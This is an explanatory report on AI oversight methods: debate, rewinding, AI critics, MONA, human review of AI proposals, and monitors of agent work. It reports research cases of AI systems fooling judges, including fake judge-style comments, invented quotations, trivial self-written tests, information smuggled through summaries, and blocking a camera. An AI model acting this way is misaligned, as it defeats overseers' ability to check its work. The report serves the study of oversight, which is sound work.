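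The case for debate is partly mathematical. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle questions in NP with the help of one adviser, who supplies evidence for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues showed that two perfect debaters would let the same judge settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists expect PSPACE to contain far harder questions than NP.

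With one adviser, the judge finds out whether any statement *x* passes the check. With two advisers, Alice and Bob, the judge finds out whether Alice has a statement *x* that passes whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Each further turn adds another statement or reply to this condition. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18:

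1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says 11 for 1 to 32, which is right, and 8 for 33 to 64, where there are 7.
2. Bob points to the second half, and Alice splits it again. She says 4 for 33 to 48, which is right, and 4 for 49 to 64, where there are 3.
3. After four more splits, Alice is left claiming that 57 is prime.
4. The judge tests 57, finds that it is 3 × 19, and rules for Bob.

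The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one. For all the numbers up to 2³⁰⁰, which has 91 digits, 300 splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would never have had a wrong half to point to.

But the debaters would need to know how many primes there are in each range, and the proof assumes they have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly, that any evidence they reveal is genuine, and that the judge gets the last small claim right. Two systems can't usefully debate a fact the judge has no evidence about, such as the result of an unseen coin toss.

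The judge's own effort may be less of a problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this effort as the fewest bits of the debate a judge must read to decide correctly, and concludes that even complex questions can need very few.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge, a simple program, had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

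### When neither debater can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose the judge can check a division but knows no other test for primes. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She splits its possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob quickly finds out that she is wrong by using a test that detects non-primes without finding their factors. But he can't factor the number, so he doesn't know which range contains a factor, and Alice needn't know either. If he challenges one at random, Alice's claim about it will almost certainly be true.

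The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because many sound arguments look the same. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find, came up naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

An early response was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which proved that an honest debater can win with limited computing power. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which removes much of debate's appeal. For a piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works.

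Prover-estimator debate keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can decide.

Bob no longer has to find the factor. He can give each of the million ranges a 99.9999% chance of being free of factors, which is right on average if one range contains a factor. To beat him, Alice must name a range where his estimate is too high or too low, and say which. She can't do that reliably unless she knows where the factor is.

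But if the number is prime and Alice is honest, she gains almost nothing by challenging any one of Bob's estimates, because each is too low by only one in a million. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this form from a false one, and it rejects both. To win, Alice needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, after some of them found an error in the main theorem.

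The method needs stability only to be useful. An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with not much more computing power than she has, whether or not her argument is stable. In software, Alice might supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each one. The judge might see only the end of such a debate and decide a narrow question, such as which version of a library the company's live system uses.

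*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version. After Alice breaks down her claim, Bob can either pick a subclaim to pursue or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If in fact no more than half do, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counted as supportive. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her by checking one of those at random. If she had said that 50 of 99 papers support it, one misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob could object that her argument was too sensitive.

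If each subclaim needs breaking down again, the chances at each level multiply. With three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a dishonest Alice, and about 300 debates raise that chance to 99%. Each debate ends in one human judgment, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgments if there were 99 subclaims at every level.

Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee in this version holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns verdicts, so any substantial improvement will require assumptions about how people judge.

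### Rewinding

Debate also assumes that at least one of the two systems will argue for the truth, which could be wrong if both are copies of the same model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by letting the reviewer rewind the system, which isn't possible with a person. A reviewer who controls the computer can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state, and ask another. The system doesn't remember the first question when it answers the second, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

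Suppose an AI system has read hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. Its answer rests on thousands of small judgments, each of which an expert could make. The check then works roughly like this:

1. The AI system fixes a complete record of its small judgments and of how they lead to the answer.
2. A checking program reads a few pieces of an encoded version of that record, rewinding the system before each one. This tests whether the answer follows from the judgments.
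3. The program picks some of the judgments at random, and the expert makes them independently.
4. If anything doesn't match, the program rejects the answer.

The method covers only *robust* computations, where the answer stays the same even if a certain fraction of the small judgments change. If that fraction is 30%, the answer can be wrong only if more than 30% of the judgments are wrong. The chance that 76 random checks miss every wrong judgment is below 0.7⁷⁶, or about one in 600 billion.

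The guarantee holds against a dishonest system with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't require cryptography or a second AI. It fails if the system can store information somewhere that the reviewer doesn't rewind.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, replacing the expert with a program that saw six random pixels at a time. The answer was the majority vote of up to 67 million of the program's judgments. The checker typically had to verify only 74 to 80 of them to bring the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a trillion. For the largest votes, checking took about an eighth as long as counting the votes directly, but the system being checked had to do about 60 times as much work as a direct count. That 60-fold ratio should fall when each judgment takes a lot of work.

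The experiment is better at measuring how much work checking takes than how useful it is. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a simple majority vote, the checker could have done without the proof by sampling about as many glimpses itself. They also selected images for which the vote was robust. Many real proposals aren't robust. For example, one wrong dose can ruin a treatment plan. Rewinding and the newer forms of debate are much better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than to a chain of a thousand steps that all have to be right, such as a mathematical proof, though Lean can already check those.

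### What happened when people judged debates

The theory assumes that judges are reliable on small questions, so it depends on how people actually judge. In the first experiments, in 2022, short debates about reading passages didn't improve judges' accuracy. Later debates worked better when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but results were mixed when they didn't have that advantage.

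In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. In one experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

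The rise after debate is unlikely to be chance, but most of it brought people from worse than guessing, which would give 50%, to slightly better. The debate group also started lower. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, which could be chance with roughly 100 people in each.

Other results suggest how to get more out of human judges:

- **Confidence.** Among participants who read a debate and then rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. They were just over a quarter of the total.
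- **Voting.** When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.
- **Discussion.** Talking it over in groups after the debate added nothing. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

AI judges weaker than the debaters benefited less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model can't assume that debate will improve its judgments.

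Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked.

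Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training debaters to win would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way. If both debaters learned the same techniques, the effects might partly cancel.

In a cooperative alternative to debate, the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest AI judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow. But two advisers with the same blind spot can agree on a mistake.

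### AI critics

In a simpler arrangement, one AI system writes a proposal and another critiques it. The reviewer sees both and decides whether the proposal is right. The annotators who read the Universal Verifier's reasoning got this kind of help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same paper describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

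*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can stop an AI system from learning to fool its judge. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The same model played Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

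Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers. Bob provided about 45% of the gain that came from using the true answers. More importantly, her accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob. Developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

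Bob didn't become an honest helper, though. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned rewards only at Alice's expense and rarely conceded by late in training. In early trials he won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

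A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 was less encouraging. Accuracy improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default unless developers restrict the debaters. Their own success was also in mathematics, where each problem has one right answer, and they expect judges to struggle more with subjective questions.

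### Dividing up the work

Two older proposals give the human a larger part in the reasoning. *Iterated amplification* works in rounds:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. AI assistants answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train a new AI system to produce the combined answer directly.
4. The new system becomes the assistant for harder questions, and the process repeats.

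Suppose a person is deciding whether a city should build a bridge. They might ask separately about traffic, cost and soil, and then weigh the answers. They decide what the question depends on, but they don't see all the work behind the answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates this to debate, which also narrows a hard question down to pieces a person can handle.

*Recursive reward modelling* divides up the evaluation instead. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes it as delegating evaluation, level by level, to automatic judges trained for the purpose. Someone reviewing a long report on a drug trial could have one AI assistant check the statistics and another compare the doses with earlier trials. People would have trained those assistants on easier tasks, where they could tell whether the assistants' help was good. The reviewer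 would see the report and the assistants' findings, and judge the report as a whole.

Both methods assume that a task can be split without losing anything important and that errors don't build up. If each of five rounds preserved 95% of the right answers, only about 77% would remain after all five. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that many methods of this kind are open to obfuscated arguments. Wentworth's point about expertise also applies, since a person who doesn't know that soil matters won't ask about it.

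Researchers can test any of these methods by *sandwiching*, in which non-experts use an AI system's help to try to match experts. Recent experiments have focused on debate and critiques, so researchers know much less about how well people can divide up hard, realistic tasks.

### Approving a step before its results are known

The methods described so far help people judge a finished answer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead has an overseer judge each step of a plan before anyone sees how it turns out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the training is short-sighted and the overseer provides the foresight.

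In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

Under MONA, the first action gets credit only for

*r*₁ + *A*₁,

where *A*₁ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An action that prepares a trick for step 3 earns nothing from the trick. It pays only if the overseer already thinks it is a good idea.

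Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

- **Programming.** An AI system wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its final reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. MONA earned a lower measured reward but produced programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
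- **Loan decisions.** A system summarised invented loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries. With ordinary training it learned to smuggle forbidden information into the summary. With MONA it didn't.
- **A box-pushing game.** A simple agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

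In MONA, the overseer sees a proposed step, perhaps with an explanation, and judges how promising it is. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the steps are small enough for the overseer to evaluate. MONA doesn't prevent a trick that fits into a single step, such as writing a program that just stores the answers to the expected tests.

The approval must also not depend on the results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the system completed the task. The system soon learned to pass the forbidden information to that copy through the tone of its summaries.

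The overseer can produce the approval in several ways. The safest is to approve only steps that would help the overseer carry out a plan of their own, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to predict how useful a step would be if the AI system carried on from there. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, but the forecasters might notice that a trick would work and rate the step highly without saying why.

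Approval from a trained model may be harder to get right. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned approval in the same box-pushing game. In the original results, a system with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath's best system with learned approval never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot with very little training, so the system may not have had time to learn.

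MONA separates judging an idea from testing it, much as patent law did in the AZT case. A MONA system gets credit for a step before anyone knows the result, as Burroughs Wellcome's scientists did for their idea. Unlike patent law in that case, MONA requires an overseer to predict whether the step will help.

A test is normally better evidence than a prediction, but in all three of MONA's settings the system being judged could influence the test. Burroughs Wellcome could not influence the NIH's test. When a test is that independent and measures what people want, there is less reason to leave results out of the reward.

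MONA can also keep a system from finding good strategies that overseers wouldn't approve. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would hardly ever find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

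### Shaping the solution and choosing the goal

In the debate about primes, the judge can't influence the answer, which is 18, but in the holiday debate the judge's tastes determine what wins. Two debaters who care only about winning have to offer what the judge would like best, like competing proposers who mainly want to be chosen. A judge in an open debate can therefore have much more influence than someone with a veto. But in the experiments with human judges, the researchers fixed both answers in advance, so the judges could only choose between them.

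| Method | Does the human shape the solution? | What the method is meant to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between fixed answers | No | A true verdict |
| Debate with open answers | Yes, through the standards the debaters try to meet | The best answer to the question, as the judge sees it |
| Rewinding | No | An answer that follows from judgments the human would make |
| AI critiques | Only if the human can ask for changes | A more accurate verdict, without a formal guarantee |
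| Iterated amplification | Yes, by dividing the question and combining the answers | The answer the human would reach with enough help |
| Recursive reward modelling | Indirectly, because verdicts train the system | The evaluation the human would make with enough help |
| MONA | Partly, because approval trains the system's choice of steps | No reward for tricks that take several steps |

With all of these methods, someone still has to choose the question or task, and a truthful answer to a badly chosen question can lead to a bad decision. MONA's overseer comes closest to judging goals, since a person in that role could reject a step because it serves the wrong purpose, but the method doesn't require them to consider this.

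An honest debater can also pursue a goal of its own. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a system can stay honest and follow the rules of a debate while disclosing information it should have kept private. For example, a debater could argue truthfully for the best supplier and quote a confidential price that a competitor will later read. The judge would be right to rule in its favour on which supplier is best.

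People could hold a separate debate about whether the goal is good. The debaters might point out consequences the judge had overlooked, but someone would first have to think of questioning the goal.

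## What human reviewers do with AI proposals in practice

Most people who review AI proposals today decide based only on what the system shows them, sometimes hundreds of times a day. They have no debate to read, no trained critic and no way to rewind the system. Psychologists were studying people in roughly this position long before language models existed.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually right. They did worse at monitoring than people without the computer. They missed problems that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training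 and other, fully reliable instruments.

Experienced reviewers resist wrong AI proposals better than inexperienced ones, but they are still often misled. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Both the least and the most experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 46% among the most experienced.

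Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the physicians advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

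Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and combinations did better when the task was to create something. When the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person tended to make the results worse. AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so adding a person probably makes the results worse in more tasks now. But the experiments measured average performance, and a company may employ a reviewer mainly to stop a rare disaster.

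### Permission prompts in a coding tool

Claude Code can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people judge these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only what the tester saw, so the dangerous command could not run.

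The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The drop is understandable, because someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users caught four times as many such commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

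In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users gave up the chance to refuse, but the prompts had been interrupting them constantly and probably weren't protecting them much.

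The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, about 13 times the rate at which they reject single commands. A plan usually comes before the work, when the user has an opinion about what should happen and can still change the plan easily. A request to run a command comes in the middle of the work and is usually for something routine.

Many rejected plans may have been sound but meant for something slightly different from what the user wanted, so a rejection doesn't show that the user found a fault. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans, so nobody knows whether users would have caught more of them there. Still, the difference suggests that people exercise more judgment when they review a few large choices than when they review hundreds of small ones.

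### Agreement rates in Utah

In Utah's prescription pilots, approval rates, such as the acne pilot's 95% target, determine how much review a system needs. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes closer review in the acne pilot's later stages than ABC News did, with daily checks of the 500 patients in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Both accounts could be right if the state's agreement sets a minimum level of review and the company plans to do more.

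Nolla Health reported before the pilot that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If physicians review 100 prescriptions, the system has about a 79% chance of reaching the target if its true agreement rate is 96%, and about a 6% chance if the rate is 90%. The first stage is therefore a reasonable way to detect a system much worse than the company believes, but 100 cases are too few to reveal a fault that affects one patient in 1,000.

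The system can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance. It can't prescribe oral medicines and doesn't cover severe acne. These limits apply to every patient in all three stages, so once physicians review only samples, the limits probably do more than the physicians to prevent a serious mistake. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a price of $4.99 a month and up, and at that price much individual attention seems unlikely.

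The reviewers aren't entirely independent of the company. Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, is also Nolla Health's chief medical advisor. That doesn't mean he will approve bad prescriptions, and he has a licence and reputation to protect. But the system can be expanded only if reviewers agree with it, so they should ideally have nothing to gain from the expansion.

The older Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has produced more data. Its design calls for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports what happened in the first five months, when a physician still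 had to authorise every renewal:

- The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%.
- It passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians thought that 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

In about 6.5% of all cases, physicians held back a prescription renewal that Doctronic's system would have issued, so they were clearly doing more than clicking "approve". Doctronic also rated the risk in cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*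 notes, and the state has begun an independent review.

The Utah Department of Commerce applies a stricter version of the same idea to a pilot by the company Legion. It requires the system to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. After that, physicians check a random sample each month. The system must also pass patients to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania.

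The figures are for the system as it was when the physicians reviewed it. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns that once a system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny.

### What a high approval rate can show

These are the rates that companies or the state have published so far:

| Proposal | Share approved | Where the figure comes from |
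|---|---|---|
| Commands in Claude Code | 97% | Anthropic's usage data |
| Plans in Claude Code | 61% | Anthropic's usage data |
| Prescription renewals by Doctronic's system | 91% | Doctronic's physicians |
| Treatments by Nolla Health's system, before the acne pilot | Over 96% | Nolla Health |

A high approval rate is good news if the reviewers are careful, but reviewers who miss faults can produce the same rate. A 95% approval rate could mean that 5% of the proposals are faulty and the reviewers catch them all, that 10% are faulty and they catch half, or that every proposal is fine and they refuse 5% needlessly. In the second case, one in 19 approved proposals is faulty.

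Careless review can therefore help an AI system qualify for less review. If the physicians in the acne pilot grew used to good prescriptions and started looking less closely, their agreement rate would rise and the pilot would get closer to its target for moving on. Legion's higher targets wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer who approves everything has a 100% agreement rate.

When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate hardly depends on how vigilant the reviewers are. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, their overall approval rate is 96.99%. If they catch every one, it is 96.90%. Nobody could tell from usage data whether a user was catching all of the dangerous commands or only 13.6% of them. Separately, each approval carries little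 information.

The approval rate limits the share of proposals that reviewers can be stopping, so people who approve 97% of commands stop at most 3% of them. A sudden drop in the rate usually means that either the proposals or the reviewers have changed.

Learning more requires measuring the reviewers separately from the proposals. The most direct way is to plant known faults, as Anthropic did. An easier way would be to have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI system's choice. Their agreement would be evidence about the system, because its suggestion could not have influenced them. It also helps to rate how much each disagreement mattered, as Doctronic did, though someone outside the company should probably do the rating.

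### One engineer and a million lines of code

Some reviewers can't read everything even if they never get tired. The translation of Bun covered nearly 49,000 lines of the old code a day. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one person would need 97 hours to read a day's share. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 2,000 hours of reading. Sumner estimates that writing the new version by hand would have taken three engineers a year. On these figures, reading the code takes perhaps a third as much work as writing it, but one person would still have needed a working year to read what the project produced in 11 days.

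Sumner read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, but mostly he checked whether the reviewing copies of Claude were catching real differences and enforcing the translation guide. He relied on the tests to check how the code behaved. Before accepting the code, he confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped any, then tried a number of commands on his own computer.

He also made the decisions that shaped the result. He chose to translate everything at once because, in his experience, gradual rewrites leave behind temporary code. He kept the old structure so that his team could still maintain the program. When all the tests passed, he was confident enough to commit to the new version but not yet to release it officially. In the following weeks, Anthropic's security tool reviewed the code 11 times, and an automatic tester fed unusual inputs to the parts of Bun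 that read files. It did this 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. People reviewed those fixes, which were few enough to manage.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. His team has fixed them all. Two of them show how differently mistakes can escape:

- **A line that looked the same.** The old code updated a list inside an "assert", a statement that checks whether something is true. In the old language the update always ran. The closest equivalent in Rust disappears from the version that users get, and the update disappeared with it. Developers' test versions worked, but for some users a feature that refreshes web pages during development broke.
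- **A placeholder.** Claude set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying that this was a stand-in until a later phase. That cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed the first mistake, because the lines match. Anyone who read the second mistake would probably have paused at the comment. The second mistake got past two copies of Claude acting as reviewers and more than a million checks, presumably because no test used enough file names.

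The new version has those 19 regressions but fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one. Few reviewers have Sumner's advantages, though, and a user approving the fiftieth command of the afternoon has none of them. As Bun's creator, he knew which faults he wanted to fix. He could also easily abandon the experiment, because the old version still worked and he had planned to spend only a week on the new one.

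### A second AI reviewer in In re Mitchell

Sumner's reviewers were AI systems too, and so was the reviewer in a recent legal case. Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney, represented Magpul Industries, a maker of firearm accessories, in a lawsuit over two patents on ammunition magazines. He had to submit a chart proposing how the court should interpret ten terms in the patents. According to Kline's *In re Mitchell* (2026), Mitchell used one AI tool to draft the proposals and a second to review them, but false citations still reached the court.

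The chart cited the patents' written descriptions 22 times and the record of their examination by the patent office 26 times, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*. Mitchell admitted that AI had made up nearly all of the chart, and he effectively lost his place in the case in May 2025. In August 2026 the patent office published an order reprimanding a California attorney over such a chart. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*, notes that the invented citations were to the patent's own record, while most such cases have involved invented court decisions.

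The citations were very easy to check, because the documents existed and each citation was either in them or not. At five minutes each, a person could have looked up all 48 in four hours. A person or a program could have done this by opening the documents, without any special insight into patent law.

A second AI system can do this if it has the documents and is told to compare every quotation with them. If it has only the draft, it can judge only whether a citation looks plausible, and invented citations usually do. The copies of Claude that reviewed code in the Bun project also made mistakes, but the code they approved then went through a compiler and a test suite. Mitchell had no comparable test for his second tool's output, so he was the last check before it reached the court.

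### What people need to see

Looking up 48 citations is easy once someone knows that the citations are what to look up. When an AI agent has worked for hours, the person in charge may not know which of its thousands of actions deserve attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, study how to find them. They tested AI monitors, which read an agent's work and tell the user which decisions to check, on three kinds of problem, with 100 software tasks or sessions each:

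- **Unstated choices.** The researchers deleted some requirements from a project's instructions. The monitor had to notice where the code settled a question that the instructions no longer answered, such as how to score a blank answer in a test.
- **Silent changes.** They altered five documented behaviours in each project in ways that the existing tests didn't detect. In one example, a program that had marked answers right only if they matched exactly began to accept answers with a similar meaning.
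- **Real objections.** They took sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor saw only what came before the objection.

For the second set, Sun and colleagues built 500 changes that altered what the programs did but still passed every existing test.

The monitors often failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored from 0.13 for the weakest of eight models to 0.69 for the best at understanding the silent changes. None scored much above 0.5 at identifying what the user would object to. They did worse with longer records. Averaged across three of the models, they found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest.

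Sun and colleagues then reorganised the record before the monitor read it. Their method groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported back, and links each item to its original source. In the longest sessions, this raised the share with the right evidence from 42% to 53%. The method helped most models on most measures, though finding the evidence didn't always mean understanding why it mattered.

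They did not test whether people make better decisions with this help, but they tried it on five research tasks with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, based on problems that other people had documented. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. In one case, an apparent improvement had come from training on data reserved for testing. In another, a check that an online service was working had only reread a saved response. Five hand-picked cases can't show how often the method would succeed or how many false alarms it would raise.

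In both cases, a user who saw only the final report would have had no reason to reject it. In a third case, nothing had gone wrong yet. The plan required Codex to improve two measures, accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases a system finds), but didn't specify which mattered more. Codex would have had to decide that itself, and the user might never have known. The added review made Codex ask the user, who chose accuracy.

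## How decision-making law tests whether a human really decided

When a company refuses someone a loan or closes their account on a computer's advice, that person can sometimes ask a court to decide whether a human really made the decision. In the EU, this question arises because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

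There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person should be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to step in.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. If clicking "approve" were enough, any company could avoid Article 22 with a few seconds' work per case. Judges and regulators have therefore had to decide what the person must do.

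### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held on her and told it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

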